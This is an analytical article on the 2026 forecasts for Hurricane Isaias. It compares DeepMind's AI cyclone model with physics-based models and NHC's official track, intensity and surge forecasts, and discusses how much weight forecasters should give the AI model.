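Is a good record enough to settle a disagreement like this one? It is more relevant than it might seem. When two models put a storm in the same place, they miss by the same amount, so any difference in their average errors has to come from forecasts where they disagreed. However, the average doesn't show whether the better model won the large disagreements or just a lot of small ones. These invented figures give the average miss in miles for two models over ten forecasts:

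| | Eight small disagreements | Two large disagreements | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If A wins the large ones** | | | |
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 38 |
| Model B | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| **If A wins only the small ones** | | | |
| Model A | 30 | 70 | 38 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Model A has the same lower average error in both cases, but a forecaster should follow it through a large disagreement only if it has the first kind of record. The models disagreed widely on Isaias, and a forecaster couldn't tell from a season's average errors which kind of record GDMI had. Melissa was encouraging because GDMI had been far closer than the GFS when the two disagreed widely, but that was only one storm and a comparison with one other model.

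Papin could also have made a physical argument. The AI models had forecast a stronger and faster storm, and by Thursday morning Isaias was a hurricane and still strengthening. Radar showed that its circulation was more upright than it had been during Wednesday's flight, which would also help the upper winds carry it east. Papin used these observations to forecast the storm's strength but didn't connect them to its track.

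Forecasters may still have had physical reasons for the eastern track. Discussions are short and don't repeat everything every six hours, and Papin referred back to an earlier one when describing how the track would bend west after landfall. But on Thursday morning, Papin explained the preference for GDMI and HCCA by how well they had done.

### Thursday's intensity forecast

The forecast that Papin published, converted to Central time, was:

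| Time | Position | Highest sustained wind |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 4 a.m. (current estimate) | 23.3°N 91.2°W | 80 mph |
| Thursday, 1 p.m. | 24.2°N 90.0°W | 100 mph |
| Friday, 1 a.m. | 25.9°N 88.6°W | 110 mph |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | 28.4°N 87.6°W | 105 mph |
| Saturday, 1 a.m. | 31.0°N 87.6°W | 65 mph, inland |

The peak of 110 mph was just short of Category 3. Papin described the short-term forecast as on the higher end of the guidance, close to the HCCA and GDMI intensity forecasts. The track and intensity forecasts therefore both drew on the same two aids, but this time Papin also gave a physical argument.

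The 30°C (86°F) sea surface and sufficient moisture through a deep layer of the atmosphere favored strengthening. The main obstacle was wind shear, which pushes the upper part of a storm away from the lower part and makes it harder for the storm to keep its warmest air above its surface center. Isaias was in about 20 knots of shear and tilted northward with height. In aircraft reports, its eyewall, the ring of violent thunderstorms around the center, kept appearing and disappearing.

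Papin argued that Isaias had been strengthening anyway, so if the shear wasn't going to increase much for another 24 hours, there was little reason for the strengthening to stop. That is a better argument for a high forecast than the record of two aids alone, because it rests on how this storm had responded to the conditions around it.

But in the last 12 to 24 hours before landfall, the forecast showed shear rising to 40 to 50 knots, which would probably weaken the storm. Papin warned that the wind field might also become broader and more lopsided as the trough caught up with the storm. A hurricane's top wind speed can drop somewhat in this way while strong winds spread over more of the coast.

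The timing of the shear therefore mattered a great deal. In Papin's table, Isaias peaks early on Friday, roughly 20 hours before landfall. If the shear arrived half a day late, the storm would have longer to strengthen over very warm water and less time to weaken.

### How the warnings allowed for both groups of models

Like Wednesday's watches, the warnings allowed for landfalls well away from the official track. Here are the landfall ranges that Lanza gave on Wednesday evening, beside the warnings in force on Thursday morning:

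| | Western end | Eastern end |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane models | Biloxi, Mississippi | Destin, Florida |
| Google's model | Mobile Bay, Alabama | Panama City, Florida |
| Hurricane warning | Ocean Springs, Mississippi | Bay–Gulf county line, Florida |
| Storm surge warning | Mouth of the Mississippi River | Steinhatchee, Florida |

The hurricane warning ran from Ocean Springs, just across the bay from Biloxi, to about 20 miles past Panama City. It covered all of Google's range and nearly all of the hurricane models' range. If NHC had considered only Google's range, it could have started the warning roughly 50 miles farther east, though it would have wanted some margin for the width of the storm.

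No part of Louisiana was under the hurricane warning, although conventional models had at first predicted that the storm would head toward the southeast of the state, as Meszaros reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Part of Louisiana's coast was under the storm surge warning, and by Friday a tropical storm warning ran from southeastern Louisiana to the edge of the hurricane warning. The tropical storm warning was a reasonable match for the physics-based models that favored a western landfall, because they also predicted a weaker storm.

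The warning was about 30 miles shorter in the west and 20 miles shorter in the east than Wednesday's hurricane watch. NHC was fairly confident by then that a hurricane would strike the northern Gulf coast, but it trimmed both ends of the watch area rather than dropping the side favored by the physics-based models.

The warning was so wide that most people who prepared for a hurricane were never going to get sustained hurricane-force winds. On Friday morning, hurricane-force winds reached at most 35 miles from the center of Isaias. A storm of that size moving straight inland can bring such winds to about 70 miles of coast, and the warning covered about 200. NHC's definition of a warning allows for this, since it requires hurricane conditions only somewhere in the area.

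Lowry (2026) reports in *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast* that officials ordered evacuations on Thursday for most coastal zones in the western Florida Panhandle. NHC's 4 a.m. track that day came ashore in Alabama, so these zones were all east of it.

### The forecast moves into Florida

By Thursday evening, the range of likely landfalls was still wide. The Eyewall (2026), a source outside NHC, expected landfall between Mobile and Fort Walton Beach, Florida, in *Isaias heads for a landfall Friday night*, and described the forecast as mostly on track. Isaias came ashore about 24 hours later near Destin, which is about seven miles east of Fort Walton Beach and just outside that range.

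NHC's own forecast had moved east by Friday morning. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Advisory Number 12* (2026), issued at 10 a.m., forecaster Berg expected the center to reach the western Florida Panhandle that evening. The advisory gives no exact landfall point, but Isaias was already at 87.3°W, and Berg expected it to keep moving north-northeast until the evening. Thursday's track had met the coast at 87.6°W, so the new forecast landfall point had to be at least 18 miles farther east.

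How much farther east depended on when the storm would turn north. If Isaias had kept its Friday morning heading, it would have come ashore near Panama City Beach, about 35 miles east of Destin. If it had turned due north at once, it would have struck near Pensacola. The storm took a path between these two, turning gradually until it was moving almost due north at landfall.

It's hard to credit the DeepMind model with this last shift. Public advisories don't name the aids behind a forecast, so Berg's can't show whether NHC was still relying on GDMI and HCCA. Forecasters also needed those aids less by Friday. With the storm about 195 miles south of Pensacola and already east of the earlier track, its observed position and heading were enough to rule out a landfall in Mississippi or Louisiana.

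### Category 3, and a late weakening

Early on Friday, Air Force Reserve aircraft found falling pressure and winds of about 120 mph, which made Isaias the first major hurricane of the Atlantic season. At 10 a.m. NHC still put its winds at 120 mph, with a central pressure of 959 millibars.

The storm was stronger than Thursday's forecast, even though that forecast was already near the top of the guidance. Drawing a straight line between the points in Papin's table gives about 91 knots for 10 a.m. on Friday, and the storm was at about 105, so the forecast was about 14 knots too low. NHC's Atlantic intensity forecasts for 36 hours ahead missed by 11.7 knots on average in the 2025 comparison by Cangialosi and colleagues, so this error was only somewhat larger than usual.

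According to Lowry, the strong upper winds had not yet begun to disrupt the storm's core, and Isaias was crossing a patch of unusually warm, deep water. The patch was an eddy, a slowly rotating pool that had broken away from the Loop Current, which carries warm water through the Gulf. A hurricane normally stirs up cooler water from below, which limits its strength, but where the warm layer is deep, it mostly stirs up more warm water.

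Papin's discussion had mentioned the surface temperature but not this eddy. The inputs to DeepMind's model also include the temperature of the sea surface but not of the water below, so the model would have had no direct information about how deep the warm layer was.

The new model runs on Friday morning showed Isaias weakening later than before. In the 1,000-member DeepMind ensemble, the storm stayed at or near its peak until the last few hours before landfall. HAFS, NOAA's physics-based hurricane model, also showed late weakening, but had the storm strengthening further first. Both versions of HAFS suggested that Isaias might reach Category 4, which begins at 130 mph, and one run showed winds of 140 mph early in the afternoon.

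The agreement on timing between two such different systems helped, because the same flaw is unlikely to have made both delay the weakening. They disagreed about the peak, and the HAFS forecasts of a stronger storm were wrong, since Isaias never got past Category 3.

NHC's public forecast was close to what the two systems had in common. Berg wrote that Isaias might fluctuate in strength through the afternoon but would be at or near major hurricane strength at landfall. Thursday's table showed the storm already weakening by Friday afternoon.

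The wind fell from 120 to 105 mph between 10 a.m. and landfall, and the central pressure rose by 12 millibars. The Associated Press reported, in West Kentucky Star's *Isaias makes landfall near Destin as Category 2 hurricane*, that the storm had dropped to just below major hurricane status before the eye came ashore. Berg's wording was reasonably accurate, if a little high. A Category 2 landfall was stronger than about half of the DeepMind members had predicted on Wednesday evening.

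### The higher surge forecast

On Wednesday evening, NHC forecast a peak storm surge of 5 to 7 feet above ground near and east of landfall. By Friday morning, it had raised the forecast to 6 to 9 feet for the coast between the Alabama–Florida line and Grayton Beach, which includes Pensacola and Destin. It forecast 4 to 7 feet for the next stretch east, which includes Panama City Beach.

Lowry writes that NHC raised the surge forecast because a stronger landfall had become more likely. The evidence for that included aircraft measurements as well as the DeepMind ensemble and HAFS. Even without either model, a 120 mph hurricane less than 200 miles from shore would have given forecasters good reason to raise the surge forecast.

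NHC also extended the storm surge warning about 30 miles farther along the Florida coast, from Steinhatchee to the Suwannee River. The hurricane warning still ran from Ocean Springs to the Bay–Gulf county line at 10 a.m. on Friday, as it had at 4 a.m. on Thursday, even though the expected landfall had moved from Alabama into Florida.

Around the time of landfall, a gauge at Panama City Beach recorded water 5.6 feet above mean higher high water, the average level of the higher of each day's two high tides. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) uses height above that level to approximate the water's depth over normally dry ground. The reading was within the 4 to 7 feet forecast for that stretch, though the water may have risen further afterwards. NHC's landfall update gives no water level for the zone where NHC had forecast 6 to 9 feet.

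### Landfall near Destin

Isaias came ashore near Destin at about 8:30 p.m. on Friday, 9 October (01:30 UTC on 10 October). NHC used radar data to place the center at 30.4°N 86.5°W, moving slightly east of due north at 19 mph. It was the first Atlantic hurricane of the year, as CBS News' *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall on Gulf Coast as Category 2 storm* (2026) noted, and the first to strike the United States in two years. It was no longer a hurricane by early Saturday.

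A station near Santa Rosa Sound recorded the highest sustained wind of any station in NHC's landfall update, 91 mph, with a gust to 116 mph. NHC estimated the hurricane's maximum sustained wind at 105 mph. The two figures are compatible because the strongest winds cover a small area that rarely includes a weather station.

Thursday's 4 a.m. forecast can now be compared with what happened. NHC didn't publish a landfall point with that forecast, so the following is a calculation from its table:

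1. The forecast positions for 1 p.m. on Friday and 1 a.m. on Saturday are both at 87.6°W, so the track between them runs due north. It goes from 28.4°N to 31.0°N, or 2.6° in 12 hours.
2. At 87.6°W the coast is at about 30.25°N, which is 1.85° north of the first position. The storm would cover that distance in 12 × 1.85 / 2.6 = 8.5 hours and reach the coast at about 9:30 p.m.
3. Isaias came ashore at 86.5°W, 1.1° farther east. A degree of longitude is about 96 km long at that latitude, so the gap is roughly 105 km, or 66 miles.

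The forecast landfall was therefore about 66 miles too far west and an hour late. Both figures are approximate, because NHC rounds positions to a tenth of a degree and the storm may not have moved at a steady speed between forecast points. NHC may also revise the landfall position when it reviews the storm.

To compare this with NHC's usual accuracy requires a slightly different figure. NHC measures the distance between the forecast and actual positions at the same moment, not between two landfall points. At 8:30 p.m., the forecast storm would still have been about 42 km south of the latitude where the real one came ashore, as well as 106 km to the west. The distance between them was

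√(106² + 42²) ≈ 114 km

which is just over 60 nautical miles. The forecast was about 43 hours old by then, counting from the start of its cycle. In 2025, NHC's Atlantic track forecasts missed by an average of 53 nautical miles at 48 hours, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. So this forecast was somewhat worse than average, even though it leaned on the two aids with the best record.

The miss was not unusual, however, because roughly three in ten forecasts have errors at least that large. It was about equal to the 62-nautical-mile radius of the forecast cone's 48-hour circle, so Destin would have been near the cone's eastern edge.

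About half of the final error had developed by 10 a.m. on Friday. Thursday's forecast would have put the storm at about 27.8°N 87.85°W at that time. NHC reported Isaias at 27.7°N 87.3°W, almost exactly on schedule but 34 miles farther east than forecast. The rest of the error developed over the last ten and a half hours, when Isaias kept drifting east instead of turning due north as predicted.

Some of this drift might have occurred because the storm was stronger than forecast. But the upper winds could also have been stronger than expected, or the turn could have come later for some other reason. The positions alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

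The 66-mile difference mattered a lot to the towns involved. Pensacola is about 40 miles west of the landfall, and one nearby station recorded a gust of 100 mph but a sustained wind of 63 mph, below hurricane force. The part of the Alabama coast where Thursday's line had come ashore was even farther away and probably had no sustained hurricane-force winds. The center of the storm hit Destin, which would have been outside the 35-mile reach of those winds if the line had been right. Destin had been under a hurricane warning for at least 40 hours.

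## How accurate the forecasts were, and how much weight the model should get

CNN was covering the AI forecasts for Isaias by 8 October, the day before landfall, and the New York Times published a story on 9 October. Measurements of the forecasts' accuracy came a week later, on 16 October, when Lowry published an analysis by HurriLab, a hurricane analytics company in Wilmington, North Carolina. Its founder, Wallace Hogsett, led the adoption of AI forecast models at NHC before launching the company in June 2026. He also co-wrote DeepMind's 2026 paper, so he knows these models well but isn't a neutral judge of them.

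### Three groups of models

HurriLab scored the track forecasts of several ensembles and found that they fell into three groups:

| Group | Ensembles | Result for Isaias |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | All current versions | Best at every forecast range, and almost level with one another |
| Other AI models | ECMWF's AI ensemble and the GFS's AI ensemble | Behind DeepMind, but far ahead of the physics-based ensembles |
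| Physics-based models | ECMWF's main ensemble and the GFS ensemble | Worst, with track errors more than double the five-year average |

The GFS's AI ensemble was in its first hurricane season, and ECMWF's had been running since July 2025. The DeepMind versions scored almost the same, so it matters less for Isaias which one supplied GDMI.

HurriLab also compared the ensembles' landfall forecasts. More than three days ahead, DeepMind's ensemble predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and put the location closest to Destin. The physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

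The lateness probably explains much of their track error, since a storm that follows the right path a day late still counts as a large miss. Suppose a model has a hurricane approaching the coast at 10 mph, 24 hours behind schedule and 100 miles too far west. When the real storm comes ashore, the model's storm is still 240 miles offshore, and the error is

√(240² + 100²) = 260 miles

Moving the forecast path 100 miles east would only reduce the error to 240 miles.

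The three-day result is based on very few forecasts. Only NHC's first two forecast cycles for Isaias began more than 72 hours before landfall, though HurriLab may also have used model runs from before the storm formed. All of the results also come from one storm. KION, a California television station, reported that after Melissa, Hogsett and a Google DeepMind representative both warned against judging a model by a single hurricane.

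### The fair energy score

HurriLab ranked the ensembles by their fair energy score, which takes into account both how far the members missed and how far apart they were. Lowry describes it in words. The standard formula, for an ensemble of M members, is

(1/M) Σ‖xᵢ − y‖ − [1 / (2M(M − 1))] Σ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Here y is the storm's real position, xᵢ is the position member i predicted, and the double bars mean the distance between two points. This is the score DeepMind used in training, extended from single values to positions. It equals the average miss minus half the average distance between two members, and lower scores are again better.

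In a hypothetical ensemble A, all three members have forecast positions 45 miles too far west. One is at the real storm's latitude, one is 60 miles too far north and one is 60 miles too far south.

1. The members miss by 45, 75 and 75 miles, for an average of 65.
2. The distances between them are 60, 60 and 120 miles, for an average of 80. Half of that is 40.
3. The score is 65 − 40 = 25.

Two other ensembles show what the score rewards:

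| Ensemble | Average miss | Credit for spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: as above | 65 | 40 | 25 |
| B: all three members at one point, 45 miles west | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| C: spaced like A, but 144 miles west | 152 | 40 | 112 |

Ensembles A and B have the same mean, 45 miles west of the storm. B scores worse because its members were clustered in the wrong place and didn't show the uncertainty. C has as much spread as A, but it scores poorly because it is so far off. Agreement among members doesn't improve a score by itself, so DeepMind's low scores mean that its members were close both to each other and to the storm's real path.

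The word "fair" refers to the M(M − 1) in the formula. The ordinary energy score divides by M² instead, which gives a small ensemble too little credit for its spread. Dividing by M² would cut A's credit from 40 to 27 and raise its score to 38, but the score of a 1,000-member ensemble would hardly change. HurriLab needed the fair version to compare DeepMind's 50-member and 1,000-member ensembles with the others.

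The fair energy score can't be calculated for a single track, because it divides by M − 1, which is then zero. HurriLab's ranking therefore couldn't include the official forecast, HCCA or GDMI, which is a single track made from 50.

### Did the model beat the official forecast?

HurriLab's analysis is good evidence that DeepMind's ensembles beat the physics-based ones on the track of Isaias. According to Meszaros, NHC director Michael Brennan agrees that the model did better than other models on the track. But neither the analysis nor Brennan's statement compares DeepMind's model with the official forecast, which had already moved well away from the physics-based ensembles.

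The right test would compare the distance errors of GDMI, HCCA and the official forecast on the same Isaias forecasts. It should also use GDMI as forecasters received it, adjusted from an earlier run. This is how the evidence stood in early December 2026:

| Evidence | Status |
|---|---|
| HurriLab's ensemble scores for Isaias | Preliminary, published 16 October |
| Errors of GDMI, HCCA and the official forecast on the same Isaias cases | None found |
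| James Franklin's season totals after Isaias | Preliminary, with GDMI ahead of the official track forecast |
| NHC's storm report on Isaias | None found |
| NHC's verification report for 2026 | Probably spring 2027 |

The date in the last row is a guess from the previous year's report, which Cangialosi and colleagues published on 30 March.

In the meantime, the landfall allows a rough comparison. The middle of the range Lanza gave for Google's model on the evening of 7 October was less than 20 miles west of where Isaias came ashore, and the middle of his range for the hurricane models was about 70 miles too far west. The track NHC forecast nine hours later crossed the coast 66 miles too far west. The official forecast of the landfall location was therefore probably worse than DeepMind's and not much better than the hurricane models'. However, the middle of Lanza's range isn't GDMI's actual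 forecast, and this is only one forecast out of about a dozen.

The official forecast did much better on timing. From its first advisory, NHC expected Isaias to approach the coast on Friday, which is when it arrived, while the physics-based ensembles had it arriving on Saturday or later. NHC had already avoided the ensembles' worst error, so a claim that AI beat the physics-based models by a day does not mean it beat NHC by a day.

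Franklin's season totals do include the official forecast. Lowry reports that in mid-October GDMI's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. But those totals are little guide to Isaias in particular, because most of the forecasts in them must come from the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms in 2026, and Isaias was the only hurricane among them, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026).

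Isaias also provides little evidence about GDMI's accuracy at four and five days, where its lead over NHC had been largest through early September. The storm struck the coast little more than three days after the first advisory, so there were almost no forecasts that long to evaluate.

### The argument for more weight

By the time of Isaias, GDMI had been more accurate than the official track forecast at most lead times for nearly two seasons. The 2025 figures also suggest that forecasters could have done better by simply averaging their two favored aids.

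If a and b are the errors of two aids, with their directions, then the error of the point halfway between the aids is ½(a + b), and

‖½(a + b)‖ ≤ ½‖a‖ + ½‖b‖

The midpoint can never miss by more than the average of the two misses. That holds for every forecast, so it also holds for a season's averages. These are the Atlantic figures for 2025 in nautical miles, calculated from the errors that Cangialosi and colleagues reported:

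| Hours ahead | The most the GDMI–HCCA midpoint could have missed by, on average | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| 48 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| 72 | 77.0 | 81.4 |

The midpoint of the two aids' forecasts would have been more accurate than the official forecast at every range from 12 to 72 hours, and by more than this table shows whenever the aids missed in different directions. Forecasters couldn't have known in advance which two aids to pick in 2025, but by October 2026 they had picked these two.

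How far past the midpoint they should go depends on how similar the two aids' errors are. If GDMI's errors have a typical size g, HCCA's have a typical size h, neither has a bias, and the correlation between them is ρ, then the weight for GDMI that gives the smallest error is

w = (h² − ρgh) / (g² + h² − 2ρgh)

HCCA gets the rest. Using the 2025 average errors at 48 hours as the typical sizes (41.4 nautical miles for GDMI and 52.5 for HCCA) gives:

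| Correlation | Best weight for GDMI | Error with that weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 32.5 | 33.4 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39.3 | 40.8 |
| 0.7 | 87% | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 41.4 | 44.6 |

The real correlation is unknown, but it is probably well above zero because both aids depend on ECMWF's data. Based on these figures, GDMI should get most of the weight for a two-day track forecast. The exact share matters little, since equal weights would add at most about three nautical miles of error. The case for favoring GDMI is weaker at five days, because HCCA had smaller Atlantic errors at that range.

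Isaias fits this argument well. EconoTimes reports that on the morning of 7 October, GDMI and HCCA were both east of the official track. Any mixture of the two would also have been east of it, so the forecaster must have been giving weight to something else, either the physics-based models or the previous official forecast. The storm then came ashore even farther east than the next day's track. Following GDMI and HCCA fully would probably have given a better track.

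A more easterly forecast track might not have changed much in Destin, which had been under a hurricane watch since that morning. It would more likely have helped people farther west, on the Alabama coast, by giving them a better idea that the worst of the storm would probably miss them. NHC would still have wanted a wide warning area.

Lowry told Meszaros that AI models gain as much skill in a year as hurricane forecasting used to gain in ten. The National Hurricane Center's slide presentation *What the Models Are Telling Us* puts NHC's track errors about 70% below those of the 1970s, which is an improvement of about 21% per decade if spread evenly over five decades. GDMI's three-day Atlantic track errors in 2025 were 18% smaller than the official forecast's, equivalent to about eight years of progress at that rate. Lowry's claim is therefore close to right for three-day tracks, but not for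 five-day Atlantic tracks, where GDMI was slightly worse than NHC in 2025.

### The argument for blending

Brennan defends what he calls a consensus approach, in which forecasters blend the best models, because "every storm has different forecast challenges." A model that is best on average will still be wrong about some storms, and forecasters don't know beforehand which ones. For Erin in 2025, GDMI had a smaller average error than HCCA, but HCCA timed the crucial turn better.

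A snowstorm in New York in February 2026 is a more dramatic example. The GFS had consistently predicted a major storm, while the AI models were less certain. Many forecasters doubted the GFS, partly because of its past performance and partly because no other model agreed with it, according to Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026). They waited until two days before the storm to raise the possibility of more than a foot of snow in parts of New York. It became the city's biggest snowstorm in a decade. Forecasting snowfall is a different problem from forecasting a hurricane's track, and the case isn't evidence about DeepMind's cyclone model. But it shows that forecasters can be slow to warn of a major storm when they discount a model partly because of its record.

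If NHC's forecasters had chosen among models by track record alone, they would have done well on Isaias. Blending models helps when the actual track falls between their forecasts. Isaias came ashore near the eastern end of the hurricane models' range, so any weight on those models, or on the even more westerly global ensembles, pulled the forecast away from the actual landfall. By the rough landfall comparison above, blending added nearly 50 miles to NHC's error. That added error is acceptable if the physics-based models are right often enough when they disagree widely with GDMI, but nobody has published figures on how often they are.

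Brennan has a better case on intensity. He told Meszaros that NHC's blended forecast predicted the strength of Isaias more accurately than DeepMind's model did. He gave no figures and was describing his own center's forecast, but the claim is consistent with other results. Local 10 reported that HCCA was the most accurate intensity aid of 2026 through early September, while GDMI was only about as accurate as NHC. According to NHC's presentation, the center's forecasters also beat nearly all the models on cases of rapid strengthening in the Atlantic in 2025.

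The details for Isaias are more mixed. NHC's intensity forecast at 4 a.m. on 8 October was close to those from HCCA and GDMI, so it can't have been much more accurate than GDMI's. On the evening of 7 October, when the official forecast still peaked at 110 mph, more than half of the members in Google's operational ensemble reached major hurricane strength, as Isaias did, with winds of 120 mph.

Both can be true because GDMI is a mean, which can peak lower than most of its members. Brennan's comparison may have used that mean. If so, part of DeepMind's poor result on intensity came from averaging 50 forecasts into one, and forecasters could improve on GDMI by looking at the members, as they did for Melissa. Either way, the evidence supports giving the model more weight for track than for intensity.

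Brennan says human forecasters keep forecasts consistent from one to the next, while a model's forecasts can change drastically. This argument was strong in the case of Hurricane Lowell, because DeepMind's early forecasts jumped back and forth.

It is much weaker for Isaias. Lowry writes that DeepMind's forecasts were consistent as well as accurate throughout the storm's time in the Gulf. A forecaster who followed them would have made one large move east on 7 October and few changes after that. By moving gradually, NHC guarded against a swing back to the west that never came. NHC couldn't have been sure on Wednesday morning that it wouldn't come, because the model had produced only a few forecasts for the storm. But the risk shrank with each further run that showed the same landfall, and a day later the official track was still far west of Destin.

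A simple rule would be for forecasters to wait less when a model has been steady. They could keep continuity but judge it from the model's behavior in the current storm.

Brennan also says that forecasters use their expertise to turn a forecast of the storm into a forecast of its hazards, which is what people most need. The Isaias forecasts support this, because NHC chose a warning area that covered both groups of models and raised its surge forecast as the storm strengthened, and neither decision follows automatically from a track. This is a good reason to have forecasters, but it is little help in deciding how much they should trust GDMI, since a forecaster who copied GDMI's track exactly would still have to decide where to put the warnings.

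Meszaros reports that Brennan's team regularly gives Google DeepMind feedback on the model. Brennan expects a combination of advances to keep improving forecasts, as in the past. Intensity errors are about half what they were during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which he credits to better models and better satellite and aircraft data. Even if forecasters gave GDMI full weight, they would still need physics-based models, because the DeepMind model starts from data that ECMWF produces with a physics-based model.

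### Trusting a model without knowing why it works

Lowry calls AI models a "black box" because meteorologists don't know why a forecast turns out right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, the hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable." He said new models usually take years to refine, but DeepMind's model ranked first almost from the start.

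An explanation would help forecasters judge when not to trust a model. A forecaster who knows that the GFS tends to weaken a certain kind of high-pressure ridge too quickly can look for that ridge and give the GFS less weight when it appears. With GDMI, the forecaster knows the average error but has much less idea which storms are likely to have large errors.

A model's past results can justify trusting its forecasts. NHC tested its AI models before using them for operational decisions, as Hogsett said in his National Weather Service interview, and it measured them against real storms for more than a year before Isaias. It already trusts HCCA for much the same reason. HCCA's weights have no physical justification and were chosen because they best fit past forecasts. Forecasters can see what goes into HCCA in a way they can't with a neural network's 180 million parameters, but they rely on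 HCCA because its weights have worked well so far.

Papin used this reasoning on 8 October when choosing GDMI and HCCA because they had performed well that year. The resulting forecast was better than those of the physics-based ensembles. One success doesn't prove the reasoning was sound, because a forecaster who chose GDMI for a poor reason would have had the same result.

A forecaster can find independent reasons to believe or doubt the DeepMind model's forecast, even without knowing how the network arrived at it. The model produces a full weather forecast along with the storm's track, so a forecaster can check whether its predicted ridge, trough and upper winds make sense. Forecasters can also compare its predictions with observations. The AI models had forecast a stronger and faster storm than the physics-based models had, and Isaias did strengthen on 7 October. That was mild support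 for the AI models, though Lanza wrote that evening that the storm was strengthening slowly and looked ragged.

These checks are less useful for intensity. The model's storm maps are separate from its weather forecast, so a sensible weather pattern doesn't guarantee a sensible wind speed.

A model's accuracy record also comes from a particular version. Lowry is excited that AI models can improve within months or even weeks, while traditional models are updated once a year at best. But each update makes the earlier results a less certain guide, and a forecaster who can't explain the old version has little basis for predicting how the new one will differ. Before relying on a new version, NHC could run it on past storms that weren't in its training data and compare the results with the old version's. Testing it in live use as well, with late data and storms unlike those of earlier years, would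 take longer than a few weeks.
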